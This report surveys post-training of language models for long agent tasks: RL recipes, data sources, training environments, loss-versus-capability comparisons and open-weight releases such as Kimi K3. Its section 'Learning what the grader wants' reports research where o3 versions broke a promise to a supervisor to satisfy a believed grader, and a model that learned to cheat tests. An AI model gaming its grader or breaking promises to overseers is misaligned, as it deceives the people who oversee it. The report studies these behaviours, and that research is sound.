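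In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the model make one attempt at a task and compare the result with a running record of earlier results on that task, so training doesn't have to wait for a group of attempts. They report higher success with their full recipe than with two simpler ones, but only on training tasks and with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters.

### When rewarding the outcome is enough

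Pu and colleagues argue that milestones and partial credit mostly make up for too few attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed every test. The model made 32 attempts at each task in every round and updated its weights once per round, so it learned only from attempts made with its current weights. A penalty kept it close to the original model.

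On new tasks, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained the model from scratch:

| Change | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Two updates per round instead of one | −17.4 points |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 points |
| Leaving out the hardest tasks | −6.0 points |
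| Averaging over attempts instead of tokens, which gives long attempts less weight | −5.4 points |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 points |

Each change had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The version with eight attempts also had a quarter of the data, which could partly explain why it did worse. Still, partial credit clearly wasn't necessary. Earlier researchers had found the hardest tasks harmful, but here they helped, because a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight contains a success only a third of the time, while a group of 32 does so 81% of the time.

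Pu and colleagues tested partial credit for the final result, which treats all steps of an attempt alike, whereas SWE-MILE gives credit to particular steps. Their finding therefore contradicts SWE-MILE less directly than it seems to.

Rewarding only the outcome may take too much compute when tasks are long. In the AppWorld training, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds, so the model had a reasonable chance on most of the tasks from early on. If it had succeeded only 1% of the time, it would have needed about 160 attempts at a task for an 80% chance of at least one success. The training used 2,880 attempts in each of 90 rounds, or 259,200 in total, with a limit of 50 turns each. If each attempt had taken three hours, the total would have been 89 years of agent time. Rewarding only the outcome can therefore suffice when attempts are short and success isn't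 too rare, but MLExpert's results suggest that feedback along the way helps more when a run lasts many hours.

However, a model may not have to train on attempts as long as those it will later make. After training a model with a limit of 50 turns, the researchers raised the limit to 100 and nearly doubled the context. Its success rate rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard test, and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder test that included applications it had never seen. A larger limit also added 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified for another model trained in a similar way. A developer can therefore save some compute by training on shorter attempts, though nobody has shown that training at 50 turns prepares a model for thousands.

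### Learning what the grader wants

A model can get a high reward by doing what its developer intended or by working out what the grader will accept. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

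The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version largely did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of its developer's leadership. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The documents probably made both copies think more about honesty, so the gap is more informative than the individual percentages.

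The researchers ran 14 coding tests in which authorities such as the grader and the user had conflicting but harmless preferences, such as which kind of loop to use. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend varied between tests, and the results don't show how the released o3 would behave, since it also had safety training.

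Training on flawed rewards appears to strengthen the tendency. When the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Arctic-SWE's developers found loose tests, which could unintentionally reward similar behaviour.

Variety in training may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a language model practises in 1,000 different environments. A trick that works in only one of them is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all of them. In the mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. By the same logic, variety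 should also favour planning and checking one's work. Kuaishou varied its tasks, instructions and scaffolds to make its model's skills more general. If the argument is right, this could also have encouraged the model to attend to the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and such measurements could help test them.

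It isn't clear how common reward-seeking is. For a course project, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the o3 experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It and o3 were trained differently, so the tendency may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model gets and on which tasks.

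## What is in proprietary post-training data, and how much does it matter?

Anyone can read how group-relative policy optimisation works and download software that runs it, but training a model on long tasks also requires the tasks themselves, computer systems to attempt them in and verifiers to score the results. Companies seldom share these, even when they publish a model's weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models do exist. For example, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

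### What developers hold

A training environment for the billing job would consist of the faulty program, a machine that can run it, the request to fix it and a set of tests. Each new model can attempt the job from the start, so the environment stays useful until the job becomes too easy for models. A trajectory becomes outdated sooner because it records what one agent or person did, and a later model may already do better.

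Tests can't score a market analysis or a legal memo, so developers also need grading guides, called rubrics. A rubric for a legal memo might require it to cite the right statute and mention the missed deadline. Once an expert has written the rubric, a language model can use it to grade thousands of memos. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on the first of its K2 models, describes general rubrics for all answers and more specific ones from the company's data team.

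A company with a popular coding agent can also learn from its users. If someone undoes an edit or repeats an instruction, the agent probably got something wrong. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou ran early versions of its first KAT-Coder model in everyday coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to collect realistic sessions, then trained the model on them.

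These sessions were messier than the ones researchers usually train on. They contained many failed tool calls, and the history broke off wherever a tool had compacted it. The team excluded the failed calls from the training loss but left them in the prompt, so the model could learn from the corrections without learning to make the mistakes. It also split each history at the breaks and trained on each piece separately.

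Much of the remaining data comes from a developer's own models. For Kimi K2's supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used an older model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models to write candidate answers. Other models or people then picked out the good ones. A company with a stronger, unreleased model could use it the same way.

The table separates what these two developers have disclosed from what outsiders can only infer about the leading closed models.

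| Kind of data | Disclosed by Moonshot or Kuaishou | Unknown for closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with verifiers | Moonshot built them from public code | How many a company owns, and how long the tasks are |
| Expert examples and rubrics | Moonshot's data team wrote some of Kimi K2's rubrics | How much expert time goes into one model |
| Records of tool or product use | Kuaishou trained on sessions in everyday coding tools | How much customers' sessions contribute |
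| Output of the developer's own models | K1.5 and specialist models wrote answers for Kimi K2 | How often unreleased models teach released ones |

Labs also keep most of their spending private. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

Long tasks could use up such a budget. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs 40 hours to solve a task once, to prove that it can be done. That costs $4,000 before anyone has written the tests or looked for loopholes. At that price, 10,000 tasks would cost $40 million, and $1 billion would pay for 250,000. These figures are invented, but the cost of expert time grows in proportion to the length of the task. Developers therefore look for long pieces of work that somebody has already done and published.

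### Turning public code into environments

Open-source software is the largest supply of such work. Suppose the billing program were a public project and a programmer had fixed the date fault in March. The programmer would have submitted the fix as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other programmers review before it becomes part of the project. The pull request would link to a customer's bug report and add a test for the last day of the month.

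To turn the fix into a training task, a developer restores the code to its state just before the pull request and installs the versions of other software it relied on at the time. This setup often fails for old projects because some of that software has since changed or disappeared.

The developer then runs the tests before and after the fix. The new test has to fail before the fix and pass after it, or it doesn't detect the fault. The older tests have to pass both times, so that a later failure shows the agent has broken something else. The bug report becomes the agent's instructions, and the programmer's fix stays hidden. Someone also has to remove the project's later history, or the agent could look up the answer there.

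This produces a working task, but it may still be bad for training. Some tests pass or fail at random. Others are too loose, like the ones Arctic-SWE had to strengthen. Difficulty also matters, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Moonshot measured how often the fine-tuned model solved mathematics and logic problems and kept only those of moderate difficulty.

Running the environments takes a lot of computing infrastructure. Moonshot turned what it calls a vast number of pull requests and bug reports into environments for Kimi K2, and its system could run more than 10,000 isolated copies at once. With 16 attempts per task, it could run about 625 tasks at a time. If each attempt took three hours, it could complete 80,000 attempts a day.

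Academic groups have published collections of environments that anyone can use. They differ in how much they depend on what programmers happened to write:

| Collection | Tasks | Where a task comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | A real bug report and the accepted fix |
| R2E-Gym | More than 8,000 | A real code change, for which models write the description and some of the tests |
| SWE-smith | About 50,000 | A fault deliberately inserted into working code |

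SWE-smith is the largest because its method doesn't depend on finding suitable pull requests. Once a project runs, software can add hundreds of different bugs to it, and the existing tests show which ones have an effect. Later work, such as Arctic-SWE (17,861 tasks), has added stricter checks.

However large these collections are, their tasks are usually single repairs, far shorter than the projects in SWE-Marathon. The public material is also narrow. Zhan and colleagues found that open data for coding agents consisted mostly of fixing bugs in Python. For KAT-Coder, they assembled over a million fine-tuning examples in more than twenty programming languages, including tasks such as speeding up code and deploying it. They also used about 20 billion tokens of pull requests, bug reports and code changes from GitHub for mid-training. The raw GitHub material was public, but Kuaishou selected and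 processed it itself.

### Simulated tools for Kimi K2

Public code does little to teach an agent to use a booking system or a customer database, and few companies would let a half-trained agent practise on theirs, so Moonshot simulated such systems. It collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. To vary the artificial tools, it started with broad fields such as financial trading and robot control, divided them into specific applications, and designed tools for each.

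Moonshot used this stock to assemble thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and combination of tools. It gave each agent tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task had a rubric that defined success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way.

A language model played the user, with a particular way of speaking and particular preferences, while a simulator answered the tool calls. The simulator kept track of changes, so if the agent booked the last room in a hotel, the hotel would be full when it searched again. Some calls failed or only partly worked, so that the agent also had to deal with imperfect conditions. Another model compared each trajectory with the rubric and discarded those that didn't meet it. This left tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning.

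A model can learn bad habits from a simulator that accepts requests a real system would reject. Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, and it used real environments that ran the code for programming tasks.

Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5% for Claude 4 Opus, one of the leading closed models at the time. A developer could therefore get fairly close to the best coding models of mid-2025 with data it had largely made itself. The score doesn't isolate the contribution of the simulated tools, because the model also went through large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning.

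### Chains of related changes

*daVinci-Agency* produced its 239 trajectories in an attempt to build longer tasks from public code. It used nine large GitHub projects, each with more than 7,000 usable pull requests. It found pull requests that referred to earlier ones, for example because they extended a feature or fixed a fault in the earlier work, and linked up to five into a chain.

For each step, a language model wrote a description of the problem that left out how to solve it. The agent received this description and an overview of the whole chain. It worked through the steps in order, and its changes carried over to the next step, so an early mistake could cause problems later. GLM-4.6 served as both the agent and the verifier, which scored how closely each solution matched what the programmers had done. The agent could revise its work up to three times, and the researchers discarded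 any attempt that still scored below 0.8.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of GLM-4.6 on these trajectories and on several alternatives:

| Fine-tuning data | Samples | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.8% | 15.7% | 44.1% |
| SWE-smith trajectories | 66,000 | 40.4% | 9.3% | 37.3% |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6% | 12.0% | 31.5% |
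| Pull requests in order of date | 600 | 61.6% | 21.3% | 42.5% |
| Linked pull requests | 239 | 63.2% | 23.1% | 47.5% |

The model fine-tuned on linked pull requests did best overall and used about 114,000 fewer tokens per task on SWE-bench than the original model. Fine-tuning on pull requests chained only by date improved results on Toolathlon, a test of using many tools together, but lowered the average score.

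The gains are smaller than they look. If Toolathlon has 108 tasks, which would fit the reported scores, the model went from 17 successes to 25. On SWE-bench it solved 12 more tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family gained between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points on average from the same data.

The losses are more convincing because they are large. GLM-4.6 solved 61% of SWE-bench tasks before fine-tuning, 40% after training on 66,000 public SWE-smith trajectories, and 17% after training on single pull requests. A lack of practice at planning wouldn't make a model lose the ability to fix bugs it could fix before, so the fine-tuning probably did some general damage. The SWE-smith trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and training on them may have replaced better behavior that GLM-4.6 already had.

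These results weaken the case that a company's advantage lies in having valuable trajectories. Another developer could obtain all 66,000 of these trajectories for free, train on them, and end up with a worse model. In the successful case, GLM-4.6 learned from its own filtered attempts at public material, without a stronger teacher.

### Similar base models, different results

To find out how much post-training matters at the frontier, we need to compare models that have similar base models but different post-training. Outsiders had little idea which closed models fitted that description until November 2026, when OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models.

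Pre-training loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". We do the same for every token and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

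Here xᵢ is the token at position i and N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.904 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e^(−0.904), or about 40%.

OpenAI measured its models on private code from its own projects. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that this measure leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

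| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140.

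The contrast is even greater for long tasks. The first version of GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's revised suite. o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes, about 35 times as long, with a loss only 0.008 lower. GPT-4 was also worse at using tools and had a shorter context window, differences that this kind of loss may not capture. Still, such a small improvement in predicting code can hardly explain a 35-fold increase.

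Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) extends the comparison to GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years after GPT-4 but differs little from it in loss. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which weakens this comparison. The newer method produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the figures would understate the base model's improvement. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 avoids this problem. However, two models with the same loss can still have different base models, and o3 also uses far more computation to reason before it answers.

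Open-weight models allow a broader test, because anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two numbers:

score = a + b · L + c · t

L is the base model's loss and t is the release date, so c is the rate at which models improve when loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would remain without any reduction in loss.

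This half includes better post-training, longer reasoning at run time, and anything else that changed with the date. With only 19 models, it is also hard to separate the effect of falling loss from that of time. But the estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code, so the result is less likely to depend on developers having recently put more code into pre-training.

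Post-training seems to help most with what a model has practised. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five submissions and no tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of task. If so, the choice of training environments partly determines what a model becomes good at.

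### The return of better base models

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted one straight line to each period and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first and 0.156 a year in the second. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old pace and takes about eleven months at the new one.

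According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI links the lower figure to its recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which began with a model at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further changes between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model gives the right token a probability of about one half.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pre-training most of the credit for modern AI. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. This fits how reinforcement learning works, because a model learns little from tasks on which nearly all its attempts fail. A better base model can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, so the model learns more from each hour of training.

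The Qwen3 models' small gains from training on the *daVinci-Agency* data may be an example of this. They were trained on the same data as GLM-4.6, but started with average scores of 16% to 30% instead of 44%.

Some of the sudden drop in loss may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and more computing power all at once. On this account, the fast decline may not last, but the base models are still better than before. Part of the change may also come from the measurement, since OpenAI says that its set of test code is small.

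Even if the drop is real, it came too late to explain the earlier growth in task length. METR's estimate of the doubling time was no shorter in November 2026 than in January, before the loss began to fall faster. Task length grew quickly while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, and its growth didn't speed up sevenfold when the loss began falling seven times faster. The comparison is rough because METR's trend includes other companies' models.

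Better base models may depend on private data as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and public training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used far less computing power than a modern pre-training run, but they suggest that much of a company's unpublished knowledge about data could be in its base model. Releasing all of the company's post-training environments wouldn't reveal that knowledge.

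### Does a developer need private data?

Post-training is clearly necessary for long tasks. Base models rarely finish them, and horizons grew many times over between OpenAI models with similar losses. But this evidence doesn't show that a developer needs data that only the leading companies have.

For programming, the evidence is against proprietary data being essential. KAT-Coder, whose training drew heavily on public GitHub data, scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025, about the same as the 72.7% Kuaishou lists for Claude 4 Sonnet. Arctic-SWE's developers greatly improved a small model using an existing set of tasks and one machine. The open-weight models in Ivanov's analysis kept improving at a fixed loss, although their developers had no access to the closed companies' environments.

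Most of these developers had their own private data, and some had outside help. Kuaishou, for instance, used a leading closed model to filter tasks for KAT-Coder-V2. Training on a closed model's output can also pass on some of what that model learned from its developer's data. The examples therefore show that a developer can make its own substitute for another company's data, but not that it could do without private data altogether.

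They also concern fairly short tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of single repairs, and a high score on it doesn't guarantee that the same kind of data can teach a model to complete a 200-hour project. Public code contains the results of many such projects, but a training environment also needs checks that an agent can't easily cheat. Building those checks for one large project can take as much work as building them for many small ones.

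Private data probably matters more where no program can check the result, because developers can copy coding tests from GitHub but have to pay lawyers or analysts to write rubrics. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In professional knowledge work, however, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

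That would explain the pattern, though Mozilla also mentions that K3 handles long contexts less well and is less polished in conversation. Most of the benchmark results came from the developers themselves.

### Does secrecy slow others down?

Secrecy makes developers repeat each other's work. If Anthropic published its environments, Moonshot could use them instead of building equivalents and spend the money on something else. Environments would help a rival more than trajectories would, because it could train its own model in them. GLM-4.6 performed worse after training on Claude's trajectories, which shows that one model's trajectories can be poor training data for another.

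Developers also keep their failures secret. Arctic-SWE, for example, needed a series of small fixes to public methods and software before its training became stable. A company that had already found these fixes could save others a lot of time by publishing them, even without any new data.

How long secrecy delays replication is much harder to establish. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, compares when progress sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

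If this is right, a well-funded, expert competitor needed about a year to get the same benefit from a method whose existence was public. But Anthropic may have had less computing power to spare or may have put other work first, and there are too few models to tell exactly when either change happened. A lack of data, chips or know-how would each produce the same delay. To tell these causes apart, a closed company would have to give its environments to a developer with similar chips and a similar base model, and none has reported doing so.

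## How do open-weight developers reproduce the ability?

Developers of open-weight models can't use the closed companies' environments. Instead, they can apply published methods, build their own tasks and the systems to run them, train on a closed model's output, or start from weights that another developer has released. Most combine several of these. With a published method, developers know how to turn tasks and chips into a better model, but they still need to get the tasks and chips. A closed model's output gives them examples of finished work, and released weights let them build on training that another developer paid for.

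### Methods that anyone can read

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released its open-weight model GLM-5 in February 2026 and described the training in *GLM-5* (2026). Much of the method came from other developers. The reinforcement learning builds on GRPO, which DeepSeek invented. GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant to the current one. The model reasons before every tool call, a practice the report traces to Anthropic's public documentation. Closed companies can therefore spread ideas through their documentation even if they keep their training secret.

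Some of the most useful passages in these reports explain how a developer fixed a training failure, because others can copy the fix without first spending weeks on a failed run. Zhipu found that a fast implementation of the indexer could select different tokens from identical input. The copy of the model that generated attempts and the copy that learned from them then made different selections, and performance collapsed after a few steps. Zhipu solved the problem with a slower function that always makes the same selection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in loss during pre-training and two remedies that worked, although DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why.

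Whole stages of training have spread too. Kuaishou, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all now finish with on-policy distillation, in which teacher models score each token that the student writes. For V4, DeepSeek kept most of its previous pipeline but replaced one stage of reinforcement learning entirely with this method. *GLM-5* gives the advantage of each token as

A = log(p_teacher / p_student)

If the student gives a token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is ln 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the advantage is about −1.39. Because the advantage comes from the teacher's probabilities rather than from comparing attempts, Zhipu needs only one attempt per task at this stage, instead of the 32 it uses in reinforcement learning for reasoning.

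### Training data for GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4

Zhipu built most of its agent data from public code. For mid-training, it collected about 10 million pairs of bug reports and pull requests, which came to 160 billion tokens after filtering. It raised the context window in stages from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens and added more long documents and synthetic agent runs in the later stages. For reinforcement learning, it built more than 10,000 environments from real software issues, along with command-line tasks and questions that take several linked web searches to answer.

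Closed models helped select some of the other data. Among mathematics and science problems, Zhipu looked for those that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. This can be done without training on the closed models' answers, because the developer only needs to know that a model can solve the problem. Zhipu also paid outside companies to help write problems, so developers can buy some of the expert data they lack.

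DeepSeek added agent data to the mid-training of V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It then trained a specialist model for each field, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and distilled the specialists into one model. It varied the context window and the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning to make some versions reason longer than others.

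### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most ambitious well-documented open-weight attempt to build a long-running agent. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and released the weights, a technical report and some of the training software on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token.

According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot justified K3's size in its report by arguing that open developers had kept refining reinforcement learning while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters, and would eventually reach a limit. This fits the evidence that a better base model improves more from the same training. Because Moonshot also made the model larger, we can't tell from K3 how far it could have got with post-training alone.

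After supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trained nine models with reinforcement learning. According to codepointer, they cover three fields (general work, agent tasks and coding), each at three levels of reasoning effort. Every problem had a token budget, and a model that exceeded it got a reward of −1. Training started with the largest budget, which Moonshot then shrank to produce the models that reason less. Moonshot then merged all nine into K3 using on-policy distillation.

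Moonshot trained the model in several scaffolds to keep it from depending on one. Its training software can imitate Claude Code and Codex as well as Moonshot's own Kimi Code. Moonshot designed the scoring on the assumption that the model would try to cheat. In tasks to speed up code for graphics processors, for example, the verifier penalises storing the answers to known inputs or quietly reducing numerical precision. A web project scores zero if it doesn't build or only appears to work.

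Attempts with up to a million tokens of context vary widely in length, so Moonshot waits for only a set fraction to finish before updating the model. It pauses the rest and resumes them in the next round with the updated model, correcting token by token for the mismatch between versions. Moonshot reports that an experiment with million-token contexts fits on a few hundred graphics processors.

This training seems to have produced the ability Moonshot wanted. In one demonstration, K3 worked alone for 48 hours to design a small chip, which it tested in simulation. Late in K3's development, an early version also did most of the low-level code optimisation for Moonshot's team. But Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are ambiguous, and attributes this to its training's emphasis on long, difficult tasks.

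### Running 51 million sandboxes

An agent in training needs an isolated computer, or sandbox, where it can install software and break things without affecting anything else. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes to train and evaluate K3, using 1,505,678 different disk images, an average of 34 sandboxes per image.

These numbers suggest a far larger operation than the public collections support, since even SWE-smith has only about 50,000 tasks. But they can't be used to count the tasks or attempts K3 trained on, because several tasks may share an image, some of the sandboxes were for evaluation, and Moonshot's software can copy a sandbox to score an attempt.

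That software is AgentENV, which Moonshot developed with partners. Ordinary containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, had crashed when agents did something drastic. AgentENV therefore gives every agent a small virtual machine with its own operating system. It can do three things that are useful in training:

- Pause a machine while the model is generating text. Saving its state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming takes 49, and a paused machine uses no processor time or memory.
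- Copy a machine, so that a verifier can run tests without changing the original.
- Save a snapshot from which an attempt can continue after a failure.

Pausing a sandbox matters because it may spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model. In a three-hour attempt, the virtual machine would then work for only about 3.6 minutes. If the host could use all the waiting time for other sandboxes, it could run up to 50 times as many, though the real gain will be smaller because work tends to arrive in bursts.

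*Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an article in Open Source For You, reports that AgentENV is released under the MIT licence, so other companies can use and change it freely. AgentENV contains no tasks and no code for reinforcement learning.

Other developers had already solved much of the same problem. DeepSeek described its own system in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). *InfiX-V1* (2026) built one from two existing products, Harbor and E2B. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) also gives every active attempt its own virtual machine. AgentENV accepts the same commands as E2B, so a team that already uses E2B should be able to switch without rewriting much. Sandbox software is therefore unlikely to hold back a well-funded developer for long.

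Anyone can copy published settings for agent training, but the machines needed to run it are still expensive. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes training with 64 tasks per update, 16 attempts at each task, and a limit of two hours per attempt. One update can therefore take up to 2,048 hours of sandbox time, plus time on the GPUs that run the model.

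### What Moonshot disclosed and withheld

The K3 report describes the model's architecture, training stages and infrastructure in detail. In *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026), the developer Tim Rots used the report to write the architecture in code and got a total of 2.778 trillion parameters, almost exactly Moonshot's figure. But Rots had to fill in nine settings that the report's summary of the architecture does not specify.

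The largest model Rots describes training has about 20 million parameters, roughly 140,000 times fewer than K3. The repository contains the formulas for K3's reinforcement learning but no program that runs it, and its stand-in for AgentENV can't execute code. A larger budget and more engineering would solve these problems, but they wouldn't supply Moonshot's training data or in-house tests, which Rots lists as unavailable.

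Moonshot also withheld some software. According to codepointer, its released code for K3's new attention layers handles only the calculations needed to read a prompt. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and Moonshot kept its fast version private. The weights have a separate licence, which *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* describes as more restrictive than the software licences.

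A rival could therefore run K3, train it further, or copy its design, but it couldn't repeat the training. It would have to write its own tasks and find out which mixture works. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* shows that a developer can make progress without a rival's data. Moonshot had only DeepSeek's reports and weights, but K3 uses compressed attention from DeepSeek-V2 and an improved version of DeepSeek-V3's method for spreading work across the parts of the network.

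### Starting from released weights

A developer that starts from released weights avoids the computation needed for pre-training, which we can estimate for DeepSeek V4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. A machine with eight H100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed would take about a century to perform them.

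Prime Intellect, an American company, took this route by applying its own fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning to GLM-4.5-Air, a Zhipu model with 106 billion parameters (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It also published its recipe and training software. The resulting model inherits whatever GLM-4.5-Air learned from Zhipu's training, including from any private data, which Prime Intellect never saw.

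Developers can also use released models as graders. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, to check answers in mathematics and science when training its reasoning specialist. One open release can speed up several later ones, which makes it hard to tell how much any single developer reproduced independently.

### KLong

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a small team can get by combining an existing base model, a closed teacher model and its own reinforcement learning. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research and tested it on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers whose results an agent has to replicate by writing and running code. Another model scores the code against a detailed rubric.

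The ten-person team automated the creation of training tasks. One agent collected papers from leading conferences, and another read each paper and its official code and wrote a rubric. The agent attempting the task was not allowed to use the official code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then attempted the tasks, and the team kept its better runs, which gave them thousands of trajectories.

Many of these trajectories were too long for the model's context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece begins with the task and the part of the run where Claude read the paper, followed by a section of later work. Suppose a trajectory has 500,000 tokens, including an opening of 20,000, and the window holds 128,000. Each piece then has room for 108,000 tokens of later work, so five pieces with overlaps of 8,000 tokens cover the whole run. The model trains on every part of the run together with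 the original goal, but the middle of the run is not in its context when it trains on the end.

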